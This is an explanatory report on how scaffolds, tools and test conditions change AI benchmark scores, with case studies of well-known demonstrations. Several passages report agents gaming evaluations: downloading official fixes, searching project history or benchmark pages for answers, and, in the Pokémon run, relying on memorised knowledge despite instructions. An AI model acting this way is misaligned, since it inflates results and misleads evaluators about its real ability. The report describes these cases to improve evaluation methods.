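These intervals are approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formulas for error bars can be misleading with fewer than a few hundred data points, and almost any study of films has fewer than that. Adding raters doesn't solve this. If a hundred people rate one film from each combination, the average rating for each of the four films will be precise, but each film is still only one sample of what its system could have produced.

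Using the same briefs for all four combinations can help, because a dull brief then lowers every score instead of just one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing systems question by question in this way and averaging several answers to each question, which lets an experimenter detect differences several times smaller. Checking whether one task is responsible for the result also helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on average, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task.

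The winner of a large comparison has usually had some luck, so its score should come from new runs rather than the comparison that selected it. In Liu's first comparison of all 32 combinations, the agent with tools alone scored highest, at 0.284, but it averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions.

### Outside services that change

Speech services differ in how repeatable they are. According to *Speech variations*, a developer guide from the speech company LMNT, the same text produces slightly different audio each time unless the request includes a fixed number called a seed. Microsoft's Azure speech service is supposed to return the same audio for the same text and settings, according to Purilla (2025) in *How can I add variability to TTS in Azure AI Speech?*. A fixed seed is useful for changing the script's timing while keeping the same performance. But it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the service,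 because it repeats one result that may be unusually good or bad.

The service can also change between runs. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. One change to OpenAI's service in November 2024 shifted a model's results substantially within a day. A model's name may not reveal such a change, since *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider can alter the configuration behind a dated name and still regard it as the same model. Even without an update, a busy server may group requests differently, which *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes can alter a language model's output.

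An update to a model or service partway through can spoil an otherwise careful removal test. If someone makes all the captioned films in September and all the voiced ones in October, an update to the language model in between will look like an effect of the voice. Making the films in random order over the same few days avoids most of the problem, and making a few more baseline films at the end would reveal a large change. It also helps to save every output with its date and the exact version of each service.

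Local models are easier to hold fixed. "What It's Like To Be An LLM" used Kokoro, so its maker could keep the model files and repeat the experiment years later with the same voice. A film that depends on Suno or ElevenLabs may be impossible to remake once the company retires the model, leaving only the saved recordings to test.

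## How much scaffolds change benchmark scores

Researchers know far more about how scaffolds affect programming and office work than about how they affect films or songs. Software can automatically check whether a repaired program passes its tests, but it can't grade a song that way. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 tasks, 27 of which involve making web pages, animating drawings or editing video. It ran every model in the same scaffold, so its results can't show what a different scaffold would have changed. Most comparisons that vary the scaffold come from coding, web research and data work. They give an idea of how large a scaffold's effect can be, but they aren't enough to calculate its effect on a particular film.

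### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Zhang and colleagues object to comparing agents without naming the scaffold. They give the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Each task is to fix a fault or add a feature in a real software project, and a solution counts if it passes new tests without breaking anything that worked before. The difference of 9.5 percentage points is almost twice the gap between the best and sixth-best models in the standard scaffold.

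The lower score comes from the company that created the benchmark. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* gives 45.89%, plus or minus 3.60 points, on 731 public tasks in a scaffold called SWE-Agent. The higher score is harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues took it from a leaderboard run by Morph (2026), a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, and a chart by Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported, with no budget or turn limit. (A turn is one round in which the model acts and sees the result.)

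Those limits could greatly affect scores. Scale allowed some models 50 turns and a capped budget, and the others 250 turns with no cap. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's original results and 41.78% at high reasoning effort in its later table, and a longer turn limit may explain part of the rise. Without the limits for the 55.4% run, we can't tell how much of the 9.5 points came from Claude Code and how much from a longer attempt.

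Others have tested the same model on the same 731 tasks. Joobandi (2026) compared three coding products in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, written for Augment Code, which makes one of them. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), used Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model a command line and no special tools.

| Scaffold around Claude Opus 4.5 | Source | Tasks solved |
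|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own set-up | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Quesma | 55.4% |

The two scores for Claude Code differ by more than five points, although the model and scaffold have the same names in both. With Joobandi's figure, Claude Code leads SWE-Agent by 3.9 points instead of 9.5 and scores slightly below a bare command line. Joobandi's employer had a reason to want Auggie to win, but Auggie leads by only two points. The scores in the middle five rows are so close together that the well-known gap seems to come from comparing the lowest available score with the highest.

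### Larger gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or HAL, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. On several benchmarks they tested models both in a specialised scaffold and in a general-purpose one, HAL Generalist. Some of the resulting gaps are far larger than any on SWE-bench Pro. HAL's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* covers 50 tasks of repairing real Python software, and these three models did much worse in the general scaffold:

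| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% for $506 | 34% for $128 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 46% for $163 | 12% for $58 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 54% for $259 | 6% for $87 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but chance can't explain gaps of this size. A score of 34% or 68% on 50 tasks has a 95% interval of about 13 points either way, and even the smallest gap is 34 points. Smaller gaps on this benchmark are much less reliable, since two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same scaffold scored 54% and 68%.

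SWE-Agent also cost roughly three to four times as much to run as HAL Generalist with each model. With Sonnet 4.5, it cost about $10 a task, compared with about $2.60 for HAL Generalist. This difference doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a scaffold helps determine how long an agent keeps working. But the accuracy gap alone would mislead a buyer choosing between the two.

HAL Generalist gave Sonnet 4.5 half the score that a specialised scaffold did on software repair, but it did better than a specialised scaffold on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. According to HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, the model answered 74.5% of the questions in HAL Generalist, for $178, and 30.9% in Open Deep Research, a scaffold built for web research, for $452.

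### Studies that find small differences

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which tests work on a computer's command line. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. Even the largest gap, 8 points or four tasks, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. For some systems, the counts of solved tasks also differ by one or two between two of the paper's tables.

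The limits differed slightly here too. Every attempt had 15 minutes, but Goose and OpenHands stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's attempts lasted 40 turns or more.

Vats and Golev found a much bigger difference in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose's figure is suspiciously low, at about 13,500 tokens per task with Qwen, or 750 per turn, though Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust. A scaffold normally resends the instructions and history at every turn, and here the instructions alone included guidance on four skills. Goose may therefore have reported only part of what the model received. If so, much of the gap comes from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause.

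Liu and Han (2026) make the most careful comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They also repeated runs without changing anything to measure how much scores vary by chance. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the larger set from which HAL drew its 50. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four also attempted 445 others.

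Averaged over the seven models, the scaffolds' scores on the hard tasks were within 1.5 points of each other, and the 95% interval for every difference included zero. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For individual models, Liu and Han could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

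They also counted how many of the hard tasks went from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, between two runs. In a typical pair of runs, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as rerunning with the same scaffold. Swapping the model changed 26%.

All three scaffolds had the same step limit, but some time limits differed. With one of the Qwen models, OpenCode had less time than Claude Code on the hard tasks, and nine of its attempts ran out of time. When Liu and Han repeated those runs with the longer limit, the number of solved tasks changed by one.

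The scaffolds' costs differed more than their scores. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 tasks and OpenCode solved 36, a difference too small to show that Claude Code was better. Part of the extra cost came from Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions, which take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent can still use the most tokens overall if the model takes more steps in it, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

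A smaller test by the research institute imec, which Morph summarises, had a similar result. On 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33 in each of three scaffolds, but the computing cost was $23 in one and $45 in the other two.

### Why the studies disagree

The main reason these results differ is probably the quality of the weaker scaffold. Liu and Han tested finished products that many programmers use, and competent products may differ little. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a poor scaffold, with no retries after errors, no checks on the work and no way to compress a long history. They compared it with two better ones on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%, and those of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Every scaffold had the same 50-step limit, so differences in step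 budget can't explain these gains.

A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can lower scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A similar mismatch could explain some of HAL's results. In HAL Generalist, the model has to take every action by writing Python code. With that scaffold, o4-mini solved 6% of the tasks, but it solved 54% of the same tasks in SWE-Agent, so the lower score is a poor measure of its programming ability.

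Weaker models may also need more help from their scaffolds. CAIS found that switching from Terminus-2 to Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 4 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for GPT-5.4 nano. Nano scored 52.1% in Codex, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in Terminus-2. Anyone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the smallest of the three models was at least as good as the largest. But model strength doesn't fully explain how much a scaffold helps, since GLM-5.1 was a leading model and still gained 13 points from Zhang and colleagues' best scaffold.

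Sample size also limits what these comparisons can show. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, which is too few to establish that scaffolds make no difference. Small samples can also make an effect look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that their models changed places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but in each reversal the lead under at least one scaffold was 2.5 points or less, which a repeated run could easily erase.

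As in the Corral study, the result also depends on how much the compared models differ. Zhang and colleagues found 7.8 times as much variance between scaffolds as between models, but they chose three models because their leaderboard scores were close. Liu and Han cite a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold and 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model.

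Some apparent gains come from access to the answers. SWE-bench tasks are based on published software, so an agent that can search the web or the project's history may find the official fix. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. Morph relays a report that Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, found the solution in the project's history on 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Comparing a scaffold that has these protections with one that doesn't would partly measure how easy it was to cheat.

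Settings outside the scaffold can matter just as much. Ye and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and raised the reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning a model can do before it acts. The share of general office tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed in all three attempts rose by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7.

Many leaderboards avoid these problems by using one scaffold for every model. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes an official SWE-bench update that did this. Using one scaffold makes the ranking easier to interpret but doesn't show how each model would do in a scaffold that suits it better. The shared scaffold can also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so a model tested before the upgrade may look worse than an equally good one tested after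 it.

### Scaffolds that help one model and hinder another

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed both other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, as Claude Code did. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23).

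Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same pattern in HAL's results for 18 models. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, a scaffold that makes the agent debug its own code raised accuracy and lowered cost for every model. On GAIA, moving from HAL Generalist to the research scaffold made some models more accurate and cheaper, while others became less accurate, more expensive or both. The ranking of models also changed on most benchmarks, though much less on SciCode, where agents implement scientific algorithms.

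In the strongest cases, Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of HAL Generalist at about a hundredth of the price. After accounting for the benchmark and the price, they also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. Bulut and the Corral study, using other data, found that models explained more. One possible reason for the difference is that stronger models tend to cost more, so accounting for price removes part of their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend on using HAL Generalist as the baseline, and that builders may have fitted the specialised scaffolds too closely to their benchmarks.

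HAL's page *Claude Code* gives another example from CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published research from its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in Claude Code and 38% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% in Claude Code and 51% in CORE-Agent. The gap for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks out of 45, so it could be chance, but Claude Code clearly didn't help Opus 4.1 the way it helped Sonnet 4.5.

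Training is one reason why a model may suit a particular scaffold. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models that developers had trained further on records of successful agent runs. Most such records come from a scaffold called OpenHands. One model, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, had these scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after that training:

| Scaffold | Before | After | Gain in points |
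|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

The training helped in every scaffold, but most of the benefit disappeared in the last two. Thangarajah and colleagues took the OpenHands scores from others' reports and ran the other tests themselves, so different test conditions may account for a little of the drop. Another model, SWE-Lego, fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls. Without the extra training, it scored 18.4% in OpenCode, so the training lowered its score there.

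Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that untrained models vary less between scaffolds. This is true in percentage points but not always in proportion. The untrained Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, losing 72% of its score, while the Nebius model lost 59%. The shrinking gains in the table are therefore better evidence that training is tied to a scaffold. The paper attributes this mainly to planning habits. However, when two of the trained models wrote a plan before starting, their scores rose by only about two points, so this simple form of planning does not close the gap.

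It is less clear whether the leading commercial models have a similar home advantage. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, with 90% intervals from roughly 0 to 4. OpenAI's models gain more from Codex, which could reflect a home advantage or just that Codex is a better scaffold than a bare command line.

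### Scores with and without tools

Developers sometimes publish two scores for a model on the same test, one with tools and one without. This works well for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, because a model can answer from memory or with web search and code. The comparison is a poor fit for software repair because an agent can do very little if it can't open or change files.

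Suppose that a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without tools and 55 with them. The gap is 15 points, but the results for individual questions could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 34 | 6 |
| Wrong without tools | 21 | 39 |

The tools appear to have helped on 21 questions and hurt on 6, where a search may have turned up a misleading page. Liu and Han's repeated runs suggest that some of these 27 changes would have happened anyway, and finding out how many would require repeating both versions of the test.

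The gap measures how much this model gained on this test from these particular tools, in the scaffold that connected them. Part of the gain may come from an interaction between the model and the tools, since the model has to decide what to search for and which results to believe. A weaker model might gain nothing from the same search engine.

A gap between scores with and without tools can also have causes other than the tools' help in solving the task. If the benchmark's questions and answers are online, a search may find them. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. A run with tools may also give the model more turns and more time to think, so a fair comparison needs similar budgets or at least a record of both.

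A small gap is equally ambiguous. The model may not need the tools, may use them badly, or may have another way to do the same thing. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved almost exactly as many hard tasks as before. The same happened when they removed the command line instead, presumably because each could replace the other.

The lower score may understate how well the model understands the questions. Without tools, a model trained to use them may attempt long calculations itself that it would normally use a program for.

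Paired scores are least informative about a model when the task is impossible without tools. For example, if a test asked for an audio recording of a story, Claude would score zero without tools. The gap would then equal its entire score with tools, whether it had written a brilliant script or passed the user's own words to a speech service.

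## Five demonstrations and the outside help behind them

Makers seldom publish a demonstration both with and without the tools, so other people have to work out from documents what outside help the model had. Five well-known cases from 2023 to 2026 each involved a different kind of help. In most of them, the maker had already published the crucial detail, sometimes on the same day as the claim, but where few viewers would look.

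### Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, someone draws, holds up objects and does tricks at a table while a voice responds with hardly a pause. The voice recognises a duck in a sketch as it is being drawn, and says "What the quack!" when a blue toy duck appears. According to TechCrunch, the video had a million views within about a day. Google disclosed in the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, so viewers could naturally assume that everything else happened as shown.

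Google's staff gave Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, not video or speech. Chen (2023), a Google creative director, published many such prompts the same day in *How it’s Made*. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg first reported the difference between the video and what Gemini was given, and Google then confirmed it, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

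| Scene | What viewers saw | What Chen's post describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | A hand makes the gestures in silence and Gemini names the game | All three gestures at once, with "Hint: it's a game" |
| Planets | A person asks whether three drawings are in the right order | The same question, plus an instruction to consider the distance from the sun |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows the ball as the cups move | Stills of each swap, after two worked examples |
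| Map game | Asked for a game idea, Gemini proposes guessing countries | A prompt that sets out the game, with sample right and wrong guesses |

The hint in the first scene may have mattered a lot, because when Chen showed Gemini a fist on its own, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen's help with the cups was more like teaching. The examples tracked the ball in words ("empty, ball, empty"), and Gemini then had to infer from new pictures which cups had moved and where the ball had gone. It got both right, though Chen admitted that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

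Google defended the video. "The video is completely real," said Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). She said that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had shortened parts. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, gave the same defence in The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), and added that the video illustrated what such products "could look like". A spokesperson also asked TechCrunch to remove the word "faked" from its headline. The video could still be misleading even if the prompts and responses were real, because the complaint was about what Gemini received and how fast it replied.

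The map game is harder to judge. The BBC concluded from Chen's post that Gemini had not invented the game, but Chen introduced the examples as "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so there may have been others. Vinyals later showed different prompts for the planets, which left out the hint about the sun but told Gemini that it was an expert on planets. Google evidently had more than one version of at least that scene. A run log could show whether Gemini proposed the map game in another session, which the published prompts can't. If it did, the BBC's criticism fails, and if it didn't, the statement that every prompt and output was real is wrong.

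An American advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's speed and its responses to voice and video. In September 2024 Google agreed to unlist the video so that people would see it only alongside the explanatory post, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was accurate.

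Gemini itself named the film from stills of someone acting out a scene, and guessed that a vanished coin "was palmed". The BBC thought this put it about level with GPT-4. The video gave no evidence that Gemini could hold a live conversation about what a camera sees, although Google developed that ability fairly soon afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* presented its demonstrations as single takes in real time, and by May 2025 Google's Gemini Live product included camera and screen sharing (Google, 2025).

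### Gemini and Claude play Pokémon

Anthropic promoted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 partly through its progress in Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which the player explores, trains creatures for battle and collects eight badges. That April, Google employees pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had got much further in the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. Bradshaw (2025), in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, calculated that Gemini had got almost twice as far in about 68,000 actions as Claude had in about 215,000.

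Bradshaw nevertheless concluded that nobody could tell which model played better. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, had built Claude's scaffold, and Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, had built Gemini's. They gave the models different help:

| | Gemini's scaffold | Claude's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A text map that filled in as Gemini explored, with labels such as "water" | A grid of coordinates over the screenshot |
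| Navigation | A second Gemini that could plan a route across a whole area | A tool that walked to a chosen square on the screen |
| Memory | Summaries about every 100 turns, compressed again every 1,000 | A knowledge base that Claude maintained |
| Helpers | A critic every 25 turns and, later, a specialist in boulder puzzles | A critic that helped with the knowledge base |

Both models were bad at reading the game's screen, so Bradshaw considered the text map and labels a significant advantage. It is more debatable which model had the better navigation tool. Bradshaw thought Claude arguably did, but a reader replied that Claude's tool could only take it to places on the screen, so Claude had to find its own way around large obstacles.

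All of this was public. Logan Kilpatrick, who promoted Gemini's progress for Google, noted that the scaffolds differed, and Zhang explained the project on its page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), writing, "Please don't consider this a benchmark." Zhang also acknowledged there that the scaffold kept changing during the first run. For instance, Zhang added the route planner on 14 April, and Gemini then solved a maze it had failed to solve before.

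Zhang said these interventions included only one specific hint, which was telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice. Bradshaw reports that when Gemini was lost in the same hideout, Zhang also told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. Gemini left the floor anyway, so the instruction can't have helped much, but the two accounts of how much Zhang helped differ slightly.

Gemini finished the game in May 2025. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), credits Zhang and describes the scaffold in an appendix. According to the appendix, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the instructions for its two specialist helpers, which makes it harder to separate the model's work from the scaffold's. Gemini had also solved two of the four puzzles in the boulder section before the boulder specialist was added, and was making slow progress on the others.

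The report compares different Gemini models in the same scaffold. They progressed at very different speeds, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths. Progress therefore depended on the model as well as the scaffold, whatever advantages that scaffold had over Claude's.

One episode is particularly good evidence of Gemini's own reasoning. On a road that slopes south, it got stuck on a square that players normally leave by pressing buttons faster than the scaffold allowed. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini escaped by using a move that carries the player to a town already visited. People playing without the scaffold can't get stuck there, so Gemini could not have learned the escape from a walkthrough.

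What a model remembers from training can also hinder it. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard, although the tea exists only in later remakes of the game. For the second run, Zhang told it to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew.

Zhang then began to let the model build its own scaffold. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Harness* that Gemini, given general tools for writing its own helpers and scripts in later runs, finished a hard version of Pokémon Yellow in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal that November. They also automated the process. In Pokémon Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% of the milestones with a minimal scaffold, at a median cost of $215, and 100% with a scaffold that it revised as it played, for $130. For a strong model, then, the scaffold now affected cost more than progress. The much weaker Flash-Lite reached 20% of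 the milestones with the minimal scaffold, but only 3% to 13% when it revised its own. Even the minimal scaffold supplied a text map of the visible area, so the models did not play from pictures alone.

Claude first finished Pokémon Red in 2026, with Opus 4.7. By then its scaffold had changed again, with a way to zoom in on the screen added and the critic removed. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* acknowledges that nobody knows for certain how earlier Claude models would have done with the new version.

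Anthropic then announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. More of a result belongs to the model when the scaffold supplies less. But according to qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Anthropic did not publish the scaffold or the number of attempts.

In July 2026 qingze built a scaffold to match Anthropic's description. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Playing a Chinese translation of the game, it won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This supports the claim that the model can play from the screen, but one badge out of eight is not enough to support qingze's view that finishing the game was only a matter of budget.

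Then qingze read the log and found that, before the rival chose a Pokémon, Fable 5 had written that it would choose Charmander. Fable 5 had also noted which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect there, 141 turns before the game gave it the item. Its instructions were not to rely on memories of Pokémon. Removing the maps and helpers had separated the model from its scaffold, but not from what it had learned in training. That knowledge is part of the model, so Fable 5 deserves credit for using it, but the run is weaker evidence of how it would handle a game that nobody had written about.

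### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the problems listed as open into ChatGPT, which returned a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to look for more and found existing solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to eleven.

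Sellke's post about this was accurate. It described ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, changed this in his announcement, which said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all open for decades. The Decoder observed that this wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs independently.

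Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed. Outsiders could learn this without a log or a detector because Bloom had compiled the list and could explain its labels.

Weil deleted the post. A week earlier, Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had written that GPT-5 solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". He now explained that this had been a joke. In a longer message that Marcus quotes, Bubeck said the work's value lay in helping researchers find and connect existing knowledge, not in new results.

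By Sawhney's account, ChatGPT pointed to the earlier work. Weil, not the model, presented the results as discoveries. Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction, such as Olson's (2025) claim in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

GPT-5 still deserves credit for a difficult search. A paper that settles an Erdős problem may use different terms, prove something more general, or never mention Erdős, so a keyword search can easily miss it. The model had to recognise that a theorem in one paper answered a question in another. It is less clear how much this depended on web access. Repeating the questions without a search tool would show how many of the papers GPT-5 could recall from training.

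### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced that the company had built a web browser with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He described more than three million lines of code and a rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture, written "from-scratch" in the programming language Rust. He cautioned that the browser "kind of works". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) stated in its headline that the agents had worked for a week "with no human help".

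Cursor had published the code, so other programmers could look at its dependency list. In a forum comment, nindalf pointed out three libraries on it: html5ever, cssparser and rquickjs. The first two come from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, and read HTML and CSS, the languages that describe a page's content and appearance. The third connects Rust programs to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. Truell had listed HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript engine among the parts built from scratch.

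So nindalf concluded that the browser was just Servo "with extra steps", and said that it did not even compile. Both criticisms seem too strong. The programmer Simon Willison tried the browser within days, so the compiling problem was either temporary or limited to certain machines. The html5ever and cssparser libraries only turn the text of a page into an organised structure. A browser still has to work out where every box and line of text belongs and then draw them.

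The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* made the opposite argument, taking the visible glitches in the browser's pages as a sign that it used no existing engine. The glitches make it unlikely that the agents had borrowed a complete, mature engine, but they are little evidence about individual parts, because a page can look wrong even after a borrowed library has read it perfectly. A dependency list also doesn't show how much work each library did, so dividing the credit exactly would require going through the code.

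That would be a big job, but its exact size is unclear. Truell claimed over three million lines, while Cursor reported more than a million in its own article. Later that month, Willison put the total at about 1.6 million.

The article was more cautious than Truell's post and presented the browser as part of an experiment in coordinating agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) summarises the set-up, in which planning agents created tasks, other agents carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. An earlier design, in which equal agents coordinated through a shared file, had failed badly. People at Cursor had tried out ways of organising the agents and found one that worked, so "no human help" can describe the week of coding at most. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) introduces a 47-minute recorded interview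 in which Lin, the engineer responsible, discussed the project with Willison.

Another programmer, embedding-shapes, was so annoyed by the publicity that they tried to build a browser with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took them three days and 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser displays HTML and CSS without outside Rust libraries, but it relies on the operating system to draw text and images.

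This works as a rough removal test for Cursor's libraries. An agent could evidently write code to read HTML and CSS without Servo's libraries, so they were not making up for something agents can't do. The comparison is less flattering to the swarm, which had produced about eighty times as much code. But the two browsers differ in quality and scope, and embedding-shapes directed the agent throughout, which may have helped more than a library would.

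GPT-5.2 still deserves credit for a large program that draws recognisable web pages. Earlier that month, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. He then conceded that his guess might have been three years too late.

### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that sixteen Claude agents had written one for the programming language C. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) gives the cost as about $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of Rust and can build the Linux operating system for three families of processors.

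The claim that Claude wrote the compiler from scratch is stronger than Cursor's in one respect, because the agents had no internet access and their program uses no Rust libraries except the standard one. But the agents had help from GCC, an established compiler that people have been improving since the 1980s. Carlini disclosed this help in the announcement.

GCC's first role was in testing. The agents had made good progress on many small tests, but Linux is one enormous program, so all sixteen hit the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler the rest. If GCC handles 900 of 1,000 files and the resulting system starts, the other hundred are probably fine. If it doesn't start, the fault is in that hundred, and handing half of them back to GCC narrows the search. Different agents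 could then look for different faults at the same time.

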